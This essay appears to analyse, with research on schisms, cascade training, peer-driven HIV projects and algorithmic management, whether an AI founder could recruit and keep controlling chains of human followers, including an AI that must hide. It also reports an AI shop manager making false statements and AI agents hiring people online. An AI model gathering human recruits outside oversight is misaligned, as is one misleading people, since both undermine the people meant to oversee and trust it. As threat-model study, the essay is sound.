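Hart and Van Vugt (2006), in *From Fault Line to Group Fission*, studied splits in the laboratory with 104 students in groups of six. In each round, a student could keep £3 or invest it, and everyone earned £5 if at least four of the six invested. The researchers faked the results so that some groups seemed to succeed in four rounds out of six and others in only two. When offered the chance to divide their group in half, 51.9% of students in the failing groups wanted to split, compared with 9.6% in the successful ones.

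Before the task, the researchers told some students that they shared tastes and opinions with only two other members, and told the rest that they were similar to everyone. This had no detectable effect on how many wanted to split, but it strongly affected whom they chose to leave with. Of the students told that only two members were similar to them, 84.3% picked exactly those two. In a recruitment chain, people who share a recruiter often have much in common, so a dispute is likely to divide the movement along its branches.

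These students could split by answering a question on a screen, but a real breakaway needs an organiser, and recruitment tends to produce people suited to that role. Gerlach (2001), in *The Structure of Social Movements*, observes that people can become leaders by recruiting participants and linking groups, and that leaders compete for followers, money and attention. A successful recruiter therefore has a following and some reason to keep it for himself. Gerlach also found that most division happens while a movement is growing, and that it often helps growth because different groups appeal to different people. Division may therefore suit a founder who only wants her cause to spread, but it will not suit one who needs people to follow instructions.

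### Betrayal and voice

The social psychologists Fabio Sani and Stephen Reicher have tried to explain why some disagreements become schisms. In their account, members of a group expect to agree about what it fundamentally is. Members can tolerate many disputes, but not a change that seems to turn the group into something else. If that happens, they stay or leave depending on whether they think they can still argue their case from inside, which Sani and Reicher call having a voice.

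The Italian Communist Party divided in 1991. According to *Mourning the demise of the Italian Communist Party*, its leader, Achille Occhetto, had proposed transforming the party three days after the Berlin Wall fell. Most of it became the Democratic Party of the Left, and hardliners founded Communist Refoundation. For *When consensus fails*, Sani and Reicher (1998) interviewed 26 members of the two new parties. The members disagreed about what the old party had been, but each side described itself as faithful to its true identity and the other side as contradicting it.

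Sani and Reicher (2000), in *Contested identities and schisms in groups*, examined a video and a booklet that opponents of women priests in the Church of England produced for a rally. The material presented ordaining women as a change to the Church's essence that would cut it off from other Christians and threaten its existence. Opponents could stay and fight the change if they expected to be heard, but otherwise had reason to leave.

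A rally video shows how campaigners argue, which may differ from why people leave. *Should we stay or should we go?* tested the idea on 211 Church officials who opposed women priests. Their answers fitted a sequence in which a change to something central makes people feel that the group's identity has been subverted. They then feel less able to voice dissent and see the group as less united, and both go with a stronger intention to split. But the researchers measured intentions rather than departures, and people who have already decided to leave may well report afterwards that they could not voice dissent.

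The Italian split also suggests that a formal say is not enough to keep dissenters in a movement. *Italian Communism in Crisis* (Eubank, Gangopadahay and Weinberg, 1996) used data from two rounds of local party congresses, where members could approve or oppose Occhetto's proposal. Hardliners had the chance to object, but they left after they lost. The river founder might keep the runners by listening to them, but probably only if she is willing to change the plan or let them run a Sunday group within her movement. An AI founder could listen to every dissenter at length, but it would face the same difficulty if recruits believed that nothing they said could change its aims.

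### Splits among American Protestants

Sutton and Chaves (2004), in *Explaining Schism in American Protestant Denominations, 1890–1990*, followed 178 Baptist, Lutheran, Methodist and Presbyterian or Reformed denominations year by year, including those that never split. They counted 68 schisms, about one for every 138 years of a denomination's existence. An earlier study by Liebman, Sutton and Wuthnow (1988) had found that large denominations split more often and that members of a liberal federation of churches split less often, but it counted any denomination that had ever joined the federation as a member for its whole history. Sutton and Chaves recorded when each denomination joined and left, and found the same two patterns.

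Sutton and Chaves found that a denomination ten times as large as another had about 2.7 times the rate of schism. Larger denominations may contain more varied people, or their leaders may find it harder to oversee so many congregations. The data cannot separate these explanations. Membership in the liberal federation was associated with a schism rate about 70% lower. Membership in conservative federations showed no such effect, so Sutton and Chaves think the liberal churches split less often because they tolerated disagreement.

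The risk also depended on what had happened recently. The table applies their equations to a denomination of 100,000 members outside the liberal federation.

| Years since the event | Yearly chance of schism after a founding or merger | Yearly chance after a schism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Most of these foundings brought existing congregations together under a new national body, and Sutton and Chaves argue that splits come from local resistance to such central authority. They conclude that mergers also raise the risk of a split, but on weaker evidence. When they estimated the effect of mergers separately, mergers appeared to lower the risk, though the estimate was too imprecise to mean much. A schism lowers the risk of another for a while because the people who disagreed have separated.

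The Methodists show how an attempt to enforce a policy can turn an old disagreement into a split. They had argued about slavery since 1784. Under an 1816 compromise, a slaveholder could hold church office if his state did not allow him to free his slaves. In 1844 the church's national conference tried to remove a southern bishop who had become a slaveholder by inheritance and marriage, although he had complied with the compromise. Two years later, southern delegates formed their own church.

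Other evidence suggests that stronger enforcement can help prevent splits. George, in *Ministering at the Altar of Slavery*, compared four denominations and found that slavery caused schisms where leaders could not repress abolitionism. Kretschmer, in *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements*, cites William Gamson's study of 53 protest groups, in which centralised groups resisted schism best. Sutton and Chaves found no benefit from centralised authority, but their sample excluded Catholics and Episcopalians, whose churches are among the most centralised.

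These findings would be compatible if enforcement prevents splits when members would lose a lot by leaving and provokes them when members would lose little. A denomination that owns the church buildings and controls the clergy's careers can make leaving difficult. The river founder controls nothing that the runners would lose by meeting on Sundays.

Pressure from outside can also split a movement. In a 1997 study, Deborah Balser compared four American organisations: a student anti-war group, a civil rights group, a union federation and a radical environmental group. According to accounts of her findings by Kretschmer and by Ghaziani and Kretschmer, the pressures included government infiltration, shrinking political opportunities, competition for resources and relations with other organisations. When the student group's prospects worsened, one wing became more willing to use violence, while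 another thought it would alienate the public.

Sutton and Chaves, by contrast, found no effect of wars, immigration or business failures on schism. Such conditions affect every denomination at once, while infiltration is aimed at a particular group, so their result need not conflict with Balser's. However, all four organisations Balser compared had split, so her comparison cannot show how often groups survive the same pressures. An AI's human recruits might face similar pressure if the police discovered them, and would have to decide whether to stop, hide or become more extreme.

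### Al-Qaeda and its Iraqi branch

Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a Jordanian militant, already led his own fighters in Iraq when he pledged loyalty to al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, in October 2004. Al-Qaeda gained a branch in the most prominent war of the time, but the branch's members had joined Zarqawi before he joined al-Qaeda.

In July 2005 bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote Zarqawi a letter, which the US government published that October. Zawahiri shared the aim of driving out the Americans and founding an Islamic state, but warned that attacks on Shia Muslims and the filmed killing of hostages would lose the movement public support. He mostly reasoned with Zarqawi instead of giving orders, admitted that he knew less about conditions in Iraq, and asked for a payment of about 100,000, without naming the currency. Because al-Qaeda's leaders relied on Zarqawi for news and money,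 they had little to threaten him with. Zarqawi's group called the letter a forgery, but another al-Qaeda leader made similar complaints in a letter that US forces later captured.

The attacks continued. In November, Zarqawi's bombers killed nearly 60 people at hotels in Jordan, most of them Muslims. After his death in 2006, his successors declared an Islamic State of Iraq.

US forces found more of al-Qaeda's correspondence when they killed bin Laden at his house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in 2011. One letter from that January was apparently written by Adam Gadahn, an American who worked on al-Qaeda's propaganda. The writer complained that the Iraqis had declared their state without consulting the leadership, said relations had in practice been cut off for years, and urged al-Qaeda to break with the group publicly. *Letters from Abbottabad* (2012), a study of 17 of the documents by West Point's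 Combating Terrorism Center, concluded that bin Laden had struggled to control groups acting in al-Qaeda's name.

Secrecy slowed communication, but Zarqawi had the leadership's objections in writing and disagreed with them, so errors in relaying the message do not explain the attacks. Al-Qaeda still let the group keep its name and standing for years, presumably because a public break would also have been damaging.

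The split became open in April 2013, when the Iraqi group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, announced that he was absorbing the Nusra Front, which he had sent a subordinate to set up in Syria. The subordinate refused and pledged loyalty directly to Zawahiri, bin Laden's successor. Zawahiri told Baghdadi to confine himself to Iraq, but Baghdadi refused. Al-Qaeda disowned his group in February 2014, and that June the group declared itself a caliphate under the name Islamic State. Its spokesman had argued that al-Qaeda's leaders had abandoned the organisation's true path, much as each side in the Italian party claimed to be the party's real heir.

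Zawahiri was able to keep the Nusra Front when he lost the man who had founded it because he had direct contact with a later recruit. But in 2016 the Nusra Front also announced it was leaving al-Qaeda. By then it had its own fighters, territory and income, and the connection had become a burden. An AI founder that could reach every recruit would not need the slow couriers bin Laden relied on, but it would still lose control of a branch that no longer needed it.

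### QAnon without Q

Al-Qaeda's leaders could state what they wanted, but the conspiracy movement QAnon grew from a source that seldom did. In October 2017 an anonymous writer called Q, who claimed to be a US government insider, began posting on the message board 4chan. Q predicted mass arrests of President Trump's enemies, but many of the nearly 5,000 posts that followed were fragments or questions. Followers treated these as clues, and those who offered popular interpretations built large audiences.

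Q stopped posting in December 2020, apart from a brief return in 2022. In January 2021 Joe Biden became president, and the arrests Q had promised had not happened. Some followers gave up, while others found new dates in the old posts. In November 2021 one interpreter, Michael Protzman, drew hundreds of people to Dallas to await the return of John F. Kennedy Jr., who had died in 1999. Other QAnon promoters denounced him, but nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

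Belief in QAnon's ideas outlasted Q's silence. PRRI, a US polling organisation, classed 14% of Americans as QAnon believers in 2021 and 23% in 2023. It based this on whether they agreed with claims such as that Satan-worshipping paedophiles control the government, so some of those counted may never have read a post by Q. The figures show support for the ideas, but not that anyone was still following Q's instructions.

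Message fidelity is hard to measure in QAnon because Q rarely gave an interpretation that could serve as the correct one. The founder's identity is also in doubt. In 2022, two teams of language analysts concluded that an early promoter had probably written the first posts and that an administrator of the site Q later moved to had taken over. Both men denied it. If the analysts are right, a different person began writing as Q without most followers noticing.

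QAnon's recruits knew its founder only through text, as recruits to a movement founded by an AI would. An AI could answer the kinds of questions that Q left open, but if somebody shut it down, its recruits could keep interpreting its old messages, and an impostor could write new ones. The movement's survival would therefore be weak evidence that the AI still controlled it.

### Repetition and boredom

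The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse has studied how some religions stay uniform among people who never meet. In what he calls the doctrinal mode, followers repeat the same teachings and rituals frequently. Repetition helps them remember complicated doctrine and notice when someone changes it. It also makes the rituals habitual, so people have less reason to invent their own explanations, and leaders correct those who do. In the imagistic mode, people take part in rare, intense rituals, such as painful initiations. These bind small groups together, but participants work out the meaning for themselves, so interpretations vary.

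Whitehouse developed the theory from fieldwork in the late 1980s with the Pomio Kivung, a movement in Papua New Guinea whose followers expect their ancestors to return and bring prosperity. Members laid out food for the ancestors every day, and speakers went over the movement's laws at frequent village meetings. Visiting officials helped keep practice uniform across many villages.

The repetition could also become dull, which Whitehouse calls the tedium effect. While he was there, people in two villages formed a splinter group that expected the ancestors to arrive almost immediately. They held intense new rituals and killed their pigs for feasts. When the ancestors did not come, the group collapsed and its members returned to the main movement. Whitehouse thinks such outbursts may renew enthusiasm for the routine that follows.

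The splinter group had kept most of the movement's doctrine but objected to the wait, so repetition had preserved the message better than it had preserved control. The river founder could likewise have everyone recite "day, bags, fences" at the start of each clean-up and still lose the volunteers who were tired of waiting for the council.

Critics point out that many religions mix the two modes, as when a church with weekly sermons also expects a dramatic conversion. Atkinson and Whitehouse (2011) compared 645 rituals from 74 cultures and found that rarer rituals tended to be more emotionally intense. This supports part of the theory but does not test whether repetition keeps doctrine uniform. Written scripture could instead explain the stability of large religions, although the Pomio Kivung relied mainly on speech.

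People may also repeat a doctrine without using it. In experiments by Barrett and Keil (1996), people said that God could attend to everything at once, but when they recalled stories, they often remembered God as dealing with one thing at a time. An AI could repeat its message to recruits and check their answers with almost no effort, but it would still need to find out whether they relied on the message when making decisions, and whether the repetition was driving them away.

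### Movements that stay together

Anyone who learned about recruitment only from famous cases such as Al-Qaeda and QAnon would expect most movements to split, but these cases are famous partly because they went so badly wrong. Kretschmer notes that conflict looks fatal partly because people see only the disputes that a group failed to manage. Historians seldom study groups that settle an argument with a vote or a compromise.

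The opposite bias is also possible. Kretschmer argues that splits are common when a movement is popular and has plenty of money, because each side can support itself. Since the original organisation usually survives, few outsiders notice. When a movement is declining, people notice its quarrels and may wrongly blame them for the decline.

Sutton and Chaves's data avoid much of this problem because they include denominations whether or not they split. The 178 denominations had 68 schisms, so at least 110 of them, or 62%, had none during the period. But the data exclude denominations that never reached 1,000 members, whose histories are poorly recorded, and many young movements would be in that group. Established churches also have buildings, salaries and families who have belonged for generations. Their rate of schism is therefore probably too low for a movement that an AI assembled in a few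 months.

A movement can stay together even after its founders lose control of it. Kretschmer describes Mobilization for Survival, a coalition that American peace groups helped to form in 1977 to coordinate campaigning against nuclear weapons. Local groups more concerned about nuclear power joined, became the majority, and turned it towards a broader anti-nuclear programme. The older peace groups were left in a coalition that no longer shared their priorities.

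## What training, testing and pay can preserve

Health and education services often have to teach a new method to thousands of people its inventors will never meet. Many use cascade training, or "train-the-trainer", in which experts teach a small group and its members teach others. Most trainees take part as part of a paid job, so their employer has more control over them than the river founder has over her volunteers. But a trainer, like a recruiter, can pass on only what they have understood. Researchers have measured how much of the method reaches the last people taught.

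### A cascade in Uganda

Mango Tree, a Ugandan company, developed a programme that teaches young children to read and write in their own language, Leblango. It gives teachers textbooks, scripted lessons and training, and its staff visit classrooms to watch and advise. *Making the Grade* (Kerwin and Thornton, 2019) compared the full programme with a cheaper version in the first grade of 38 schools. A public lottery determined which schools received the full programme, the cheaper version or neither.

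In the full version, Mango Tree's staff trained the teachers directly. In the cheaper version, they trained government tutors, who then trained the teachers, so each teacher was two links from Mango Tree instead of one.

After a year, the full version had raised reading scores by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread) and writing scores by 0.45. Few school programmes achieve gains this large. The cheaper version raised reading scores by only 0.13, which could easily be chance, and its pupils scored 0.33 lower on writing sentences than pupils whose teachers had received no help.

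The extra link was only one of several differences between the versions.

| | Full version | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| Who trained the teachers | Mango Tree staff | Government tutors |
| Training before each term | Residential | Non-residential |
| Support visits per term | 5 | 2 |
| Slates and wall clocks | Yes | No |
| Parent meetings in the budget | Yes | No |
| Cost per pupil | $19.88 | $7.14 |

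Each school received its version as a package, so nobody can tell how much of the shortfall came from the extra link. Kerwin and Thornton suspect that the other cuts mattered. Pupils with slates spent more time writing their own text, while pupils in the cheaper version spent more time tracing letters in the air. Teachers who change their methods may also get worse before they improve, and two visits a term may have been too few to help them through that period. A founder could have the same trouble with half-trained recruits, who have given up their own methods but not yet learned hers.

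Neglect by the tutors seems a less likely explanation. According to Mango Tree's records, a tutor did not hold all the training days, but there was no systematic difference in how completely the two versions reached schools.

Whether the cascade looks worthwhile also depends on the test. Pupils in the comparison schools scored 6.0 at naming letters. The full version added about 9.5 to this and the cheaper cascade about 3.8, although the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Because the cascade cost 64% less, it did slightly better per dollar on this measure, but it did more than 40% worse per dollar on reading as a whole. An evaluator who tested only letter names might have recommended it. Similarly, an evaluator who asked river recruits only about the day of the clean-up might find that they all knew it, and miss that few could keep a useful record of the bags.

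The effects of good teaching can last for years once it reaches pupils. Buhl-Wiggers, Kerwin and colleagues (2024), in *Reading for Life*, followed pupils from a later trial of the programme in 128 schools and found that 58% of the gain in local-language reading remained five to six years after the programme ended. By contrast, most of the effect AI persuaders had on people's opinions was gone within 10 months. A founder's recruits will probably keep a skill they practise every week longer than an opinion they seldom discuss.

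### How much support trainers need

An extra link in the training chain did no harm in a trial at 24 American college counselling centres. *Cost-effectiveness of train-the-trainer versus expert consultation training models for implementing interpersonal psychotherapy* (Raghavan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of teaching therapists a talking treatment for depression and eating disorders. At some centres, an outside expert taught all the therapists in a two-day workshop and then offered monthly phone calls for up to a year. At the others, the expert taught one therapist, who tried the treatment on up to two clients under supervision and attended a second workshop on how to teach it. The expert kept supervising these trainers until they seemed ready to train their colleagues.

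Raters then listened to recordings of therapy sessions without knowing how each therapist had learned the treatment. Therapists taught by a colleague followed the method about as closely as those taught by the expert, and scored slightly higher for skill, by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 2. Training them cost more, at $3,407 per therapist compared with $2,055. The comparison covers only 115 of the 184 therapists who joined, so differences in who dropped out could have affected it.

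The in-house trainers offered their colleagues weekly meetings, while the expert offered monthly calls. In Uganda, by contrast, the extra link came with fewer visits. How much contact trainers and trainees have may therefore matter more than the number of links, but the two programmes differed in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

In a smaller trial, reported in *Implementation fidelity, student outcomes, and cost-effectiveness of train-the-trainer strategies*, Eiraldi, Lawson and colleagues (2024) tried to measure what continuing support for the trainers adds. They prepared therapists in 22 city schools to run an eight-session group treatment for anxious children. The therapists and their supervisors attended workshops and took a test, and anyone who scored below 80% received more teaching. The supervisors then coached the therapists. In some schools, chosen at random,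 the supervisors also had weekly online consultations with the research team.

Therapists whose supervisors had this extra help covered 94% of the prescribed content, compared with 89% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Children improved about equally with or without the consultations, which raised the average cost of running a group from $1,002 to $1,431. Eiraldi and colleagues conclude that the cheaper arrangement was better value.

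However, the pandemic cut the trial short at 33 therapists, too few to rule out a useful benefit. A difference of five percentage points might not matter to a school, but it would grow in a chain. If each link preserved 89% of the content, 70% would remain after three links, compared with 83% if each link preserved 94%. The research team had also taught the therapists in both groups directly, so nobody depended entirely on a supervisor's version of the treatment. The result is therefore weak evidence about a chain in which later recruits never meet anyone from the centre.

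Wider evidence on continuing support is mixed. The systematic review *Effectiveness of training methods for delivery of evidence-based psychotherapies* found only weak evidence that consultation after training makes therapists follow a method more closely. *Therapist Delivery of Evidence Based Practice (EBP) Strategies in a System-Driven Implementation* cites several studies in which consultation seemed to help and some in which it did not. In one of the latter, therapists with continuing supervision reported using more of the method, but observers saw no such difference. A founder who relies on recruits' accounts of their own conduct could easily conclude, wrongly, that her training works.

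### Seven cohorts in Norway

In 1999 the Norwegian government began spreading an American program for families of children with behavior problems. Therapists teach parents to encourage good behavior, set limits and avoid escalating arguments. The developers' team trained the first group of Norwegian therapists, and a team drawn from that group then took over the training. *Scaling up an Empirically Supported Intervention with Long-Term Outcomes* (Askeland, Forgatch and colleagues, 2019) reports that 521 therapists in seven groups had started training by 2017, and 491 of them qualified.

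| Cohort (year it qualified) | Therapists who qualified | Average fidelity score, out of 9 | Share still practising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2001) | 34 | 6.94 | 24% |
| 2 (2003) | 79 | 6.34 | 37% |
| 3 (2006) | 69 | 6.95 | 57% |
| 4 (2009) | 111 | 6.89 | 61% |
| 5 (2011) | 73 | 6.80 | 74% |
| 6 (2015) | 90 | 6.93 | 90% |
| 7 (2017) | 35 | 7.03 | 100% |

The programme calls these seven groups generations, but each was not always taught by the one before it. The same people ran the national team for its first ten years, and they had learned from the method's American developers, so a therapist in the fourth cohort could have been taught by someone the developers had trained. Some therapists are further removed from the developers, because the team picks the most competent therapists from each cohort to train and coach later ones. But the scores mainly show that a central team can keep teaching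 a method well for many years.

The scores held up even though later therapists had less education, apparently because their training was long. In the first cohort, 53% of the therapists had advanced qualifications, mostly in psychology or psychiatry. In the later cohorts this fell to 13%, as the programme moved from specialist clinics into schools and local services.

Before a trainee starts, their employer agrees in writing to let them spend at least 40% of their working time on the programme. Training lasts 18 months, with 21 days of workshops and a day of group coaching every fortnight. Trainees treat at least five families and film the sessions, and coaches use the recordings to correct the trainees.

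To qualify, a trainee submits recordings of four sessions on encouragement and discipline. In some, they introduce these techniques to parents, and in others they help parents who struggle with them. A rater from another region scores each recording from 1 to 9 in five categories, including knowledge of the method and skill at teaching it. A score of 7 or more counts as good work, and the trainee needs an average of at least 6.0. If the result is in doubt, the raters discuss it, and their two leaders settle any disagreement. A trainee who fails a recording receives written comments and an offer of extra coaching, and can resubmit up to three times.

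The raters are also checked. They are qualified therapists with about 40 hours of extra training, they compare their scores at regular meetings, and each year they take a test that the American developers run. Without an outside test like this, the trainers' and raters' standards could drift together. A therapist in the seventh cohort might then score 7 for work that would have scored 5 in the first, and the table would not show the difference.

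### What the Norwegian scores leave out

The pass mark accounts for some of the stability, because the average among people who passed could not be below 6.0, however badly the training went. Askeland and colleagues analysed 1,964 recordings, exactly four for each therapist who qualified, so the averages apparently exclude failed attempts.

Counting those failures probably would not have changed the results much. Seventy-five trainees failed at least one recording, and 11 of the 502 who submitted recordings never passed. Suppose that each of the 75 scored two points lower on a failed recording than on its replacement. Counting first attempts would then lower the overall average by less than 0.1 points if each of them had failed one recording, and by about 0.3 points if each had failed all four.

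The pass mark made the averages look better, but more usefully, it also kept people who had not learned the method from working with families as certified therapists or teaching the method to others. In a movement without such a test, a careless recruit can bring in as many people as a careful one and teach them all a careless version of the message.

The average score fell to 6.34 when the Norwegian team trained a cohort for the first time. The third cohort scored as highly as the first, perhaps because the trainers had improved with practice. Most recruiters in a movement never get that practice, since they bring in a few friends and then stop. If each new set of trainers had lowered the average by another 0.6 points, the third cohort would have averaged 5.74, below the pass mark.

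Askeland and colleagues have no scores from after certification, because rating recordings is slow and expensive. Therapists continue to receive coaching, with 16 days over the first two years and at least three a year after that. *Is There a Scale-up Penalty?* (Tommeraas and Ogden, 2015) reports that therapists also had to attend 85% of their supervision groups and provide two to eight recordings a year to stay certified. These requirements probably discourage drift, but they don't show how much has occurred.

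Experience elsewhere gives some reason to worry. *Sustaining clinician penetration, attitudes and knowledge in cognitive-behavioral therapy for youth anxiety* followed clinicians for two years after they had learned a treatment for anxious children. The clinicians said they still used it, but they left out the exposure tasks, in which a child practises facing what frightens them. The clinicians' knowledge of the treatment had also declined.

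The children's outcomes are the best evidence that therapists preserved the Norwegian method outside the test. Earlier researchers had expected programmes like this to lose 25% to 50% of their benefit when they spread beyond the first specialists. Tommeraas and Ogden compared 59 children from an early study with 263 treated during the national expansion, and found no loss of benefit. The comparison covers only the first three cohorts, and with 59 children in the early group it could have missed a modest decline. But the families were part of therapists' ordinary work, which is a harder test than four recordings that trainees know will be marked.

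### Paying recruits to teach each other

Few founders could give every recruit 18 months of training. Some HIV-prevention projects have managed with much less, and their recruits bring in further recruits as members of a movement do. In a peer-driven intervention, a project teaches drug injectors a short set of facts on avoiding infection, then rewards them for teaching other injectors those facts and sending them to the project. Staff give each new arrival a short test on what the recruiter was supposed to teach. The new arrival can then become a recruiter too.

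*Harnessing Peer Networks as an Instrument for AIDS Prevention*, by Broadhead, Heckathorn and colleagues, described an intervention in eastern Connecticut that was an alternative to sending salaried outreach workers onto the streets, where project staff can seldom observe how well they teach.

*Relying on injection drug users to prevent HIV in Ukraine* (Datsenko, Smyrnov and Broadhead, 2012) reports on projects in 12 cities that recruited 8,115 drug injectors in six months. Of these, 2,782 had never used such services before, and 87% of them scored at least 7 out of 8 on a test of what their recruiters had taught them.

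The other 5,333 had taken part a year earlier and returned to learn a second set of facts, also from other injectors. On the new material, 89.6% scored 7 or more. On the original material, 86.4% did, up from 81.5% of the same group the year before, although people usually forget material over that time. Datsenko and colleagues credit the repetition built into the scheme. Returning participants had seen the test before, and those who had since recruited others would have had to explain the facts themselves.

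Two of the three authors worked for the organisation that ran the projects, and Broadhead had helped to develop the method. Their short report gives no scores from before the teaching, so some recruits may already have known the answers. Even so, drug injectors with little training can evidently pass on a short set of facts. Participants in the triclosan experiments lost about a fifth of what they heard at each link, but they had no test to prepare for and nothing to gain from accuracy.

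The 87% measures how well the facts pass from one recruiter to one recruit, however many generations separate that recruit from the first participants. Every recruit visits the project before recruiting anyone, so staff can correct mistakes before they spread. Suppose that only people who pass the test can teach the facts to others, and that 87% of their recruits pass. Without the visits, 66% of the third generation and 25% of the tenth would know the facts. If staff teach everyone who comes in, 87% of every generation would arrive knowing them.

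The Norwegian therapists and the Ukrainian drug injectors had very different lives and amounts of training, but in both programmes somebody from the centre met or watched each person before that person taught anyone else. The programmes' success is therefore poor evidence that a founder could train her first recruits thoroughly and then leave the rest to them.

The river founder could use the method by asking every new recruit to phone her before inviting anyone, and spending two minutes checking that they know the day, the record of bags and the rule about fences. With 39 recruits, this would take her less than an hour and a half. With a thousand, it would take more than 33 hours, and she would need helpers, whose work somebody would have to check.

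### What the reward pays for

A founder who pays for each new recruit gives recruiters a reason to hurry the teaching. Two Ukrainian projects for female sex workers, described in *Accessing and educating female sex workers in Ukraine via a peer-driven intervention* (Matiyash, Smyrnov and Broadhead, 2012), dealt with this by rewarding test scores. The better her recruit did on the test, the more tickets a recruiter earned for a weekly prize draw. The projects recruited 532 and 437 women in six months, two to three times as many new women as in the previous six months. These results show that the scheme attracted women, but the paper gives no test scores to show whether it taught them well.

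Stricter rewards may also slow recruitment, because teaching someone properly takes longer than just sending them to the project. For example, a founder who pays for every recruit might get 500 people, while one who pays by test score might get 400 who have learned more.

Which result is better depends on what the founder needs. If 60% of the larger group had learned the material well, that would be 300 recruits. The smaller group would need 75% to match that number. But a founder who is harmed by badly informed recruits might prefer the smaller group even if it had fewer well-informed ones, because it would also have fewer people likely to do the wrong thing.

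Rewards also attract people who want the money without doing the work. Public-health surveys that recruit through coupons usually pay participants for taking part and again for each person they send. The coupons are worth money to strangers, so participants have a reason to sell them. In 2008 the sociologist Greg Scott described drug injectors in Chicago who sold their coupons instead of giving them to people they knew. Robert Broadhead disputed Scott's account in the same journal, and one set of interviews cannot show how common such sales are.

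Some participants also try to enrol more than once under different names. Projects have recorded features such as scars, tattoos and forearm size so that staff can recognise people who return. This works only if recruits appear in person. An online founder who paid for each new account would find it much harder to tell whether ten accounts belonged to ten people or to one.

Paying by test score makes selling coupons less attractive, because a stranger who has learned nothing earns the seller little. But it also tempts recruiters to teach only the answers, which someone who has already taken an eight-question test can do in a few minutes. The recruit would score well and might remember the answers a year later, but would struggle with any situation the questions did not cover.

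A project can make this harder by changing the questions or asking recruits to explain what they would do in a particular case. The Norwegian programme went further and scored what therapists did with real families. Good practice is difficult to fake for a whole session, but a trainee who knows which sessions count can prepare for them and relax afterwards. The river founder could check her recruits' work in a similar way by opening a few of their bags at random.

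### The cost of meeting everyone

The successful programmes depended on resources that many founders would not have. Norway's ministries paid for a permanent national centre, and employers gave up two fifths of their trainees' working time. The HIV projects offered services that people wanted, which gave recruits a reason to come in and take a test. A founder without money or a public office would have to give recruits some other reason to make contact.

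The findings about people should still apply if the founder is an AI, since human recruits would still be teaching other human recruits. They would apply less well to an AI that had to hide, because the Norwegian team knew every therapist's name and workplace, and the HIV projects met every recruit in person.

Testing also works only if recruits accept it. Some therapists in the first Norwegian cohort refused to follow the quality checks or to work with the coach the team had assigned them. They had learned the method from its inventors and had the highest qualifications of any cohort, so a lack of training is unlikely to have been the problem. The team responded by becoming more involved in choosing later trainees and looking for people whose character suited the programme. It could also withhold a certificate that therapists needed to keep practising the method. The river founder has no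 similar power over volunteers, who can refuse the founder's phone call and still go to the river on Saturday with ten friends.

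## Whether an AI could control later recruits directly

The river founder could not phone a thousand recruits without helpers, but an AI founder could talk to all of them at once. If the river flooded on Friday night, the AI could tell every recruit the new date in the same words, note who had replied and try the others again. A third-generation recruit would hear about the change directly from the founder instead of through earlier recruits.

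Direct contact with later recruits is the strongest reason to think that an AI could keep control where human founders have lost it. Norway needed a permanent national team to check its therapists, and software could do some of that work cheaply. An AI could remember which recruits misunderstood the rule about fences last month, and compare this month's bag counts with earlier ones. If recruits could ask the AI founder themselves, a recruiter who falsely told them that the council had already agreed to pay for bins would struggle to mislead them for long.

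The AI would still need the recruits' names, which the man who recruited the running club might never share. Direct contact would also make mistakes harder to catch. In a tree of human recruiters, one branch may hear the wrong day while the others hear the right one, and people from different branches can discover the error by comparing what they were told. If the AI gets the day wrong, all 39 recruits hear the same wrong day, so comparing what they were told would make them more confident in it.

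### Software that already manages people

Ride-hailing apps direct large numbers of drivers who rarely deal with a human manager. The app offers each driver a trip, sets the fare, tracks the car, collects passengers' ratings and can suspend drivers who score badly. Researchers call this algorithmic management. Each driver gets instructions directly from the app, so adding drivers does not make the instructions less accurate.

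Drivers follow the app because it pays them for each trip and can easily check whether they made it. But the app's direct contact with every driver cannot stop drivers from coordinating with each other in ways its owners do not want. In 2019, some drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, switched off their apps together shortly before flights landed so that the software would detect a shortage and raise fares.

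Closer monitoring may also make people less willing to cooperate. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) cites research in which workers under more algorithmic monitoring or data collection reported less trust and more concern about privacy. It also cites studies that suggest workers may avoid tasks that involve tracking, and that describe tools that help online workers expose bad employers and act together. Drivers who need the income may accept monitoring that would deter a river volunteer.

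The company Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of small businesses. According to Fortune (2026), when the company's café needed a barista, an agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. At the company's shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers.

PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna monitors the shop's employees. Luna also told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it doesn't, and claimed to have signed the lease. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while using a contractor website's list of countries. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes the false statements as lies. Confusion is at least as likely, because Luna speaks through a fast, cheap model that is prone to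 it.

The shop shows that an AI can recruit people and give them daily instructions. But Andon Labs legally employs the two recruits and guarantees their pay, which gives them a reason to follow Luna, the AI, apart from Luna's own influence. Both are first-generation recruits, so the shop provides little evidence of what would happen if they brought in others.

### People hired through RentAHuman

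RentAHuman, launched in February 2026, is a website where AI agents can hire people for tasks. It reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks and now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. A profile shows only that somebody signed up, but agents have hired some people. Semafor describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that the beer was running low, and paid a person to deliver more.

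For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 job listings that were public on 20 February. Software had posted 99 of them (32.7%). Of these, 52 came through API keys, codes that let a program use the site, and 47 through MCP, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools.

People can use both channels, so the 99 listings may not all come from AI employers. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, which suggests automation, but a person could have written them in advance and posted them with a simple script. AI employers could also have posted some of the other 204 listings, because an agent can operate a web browser.

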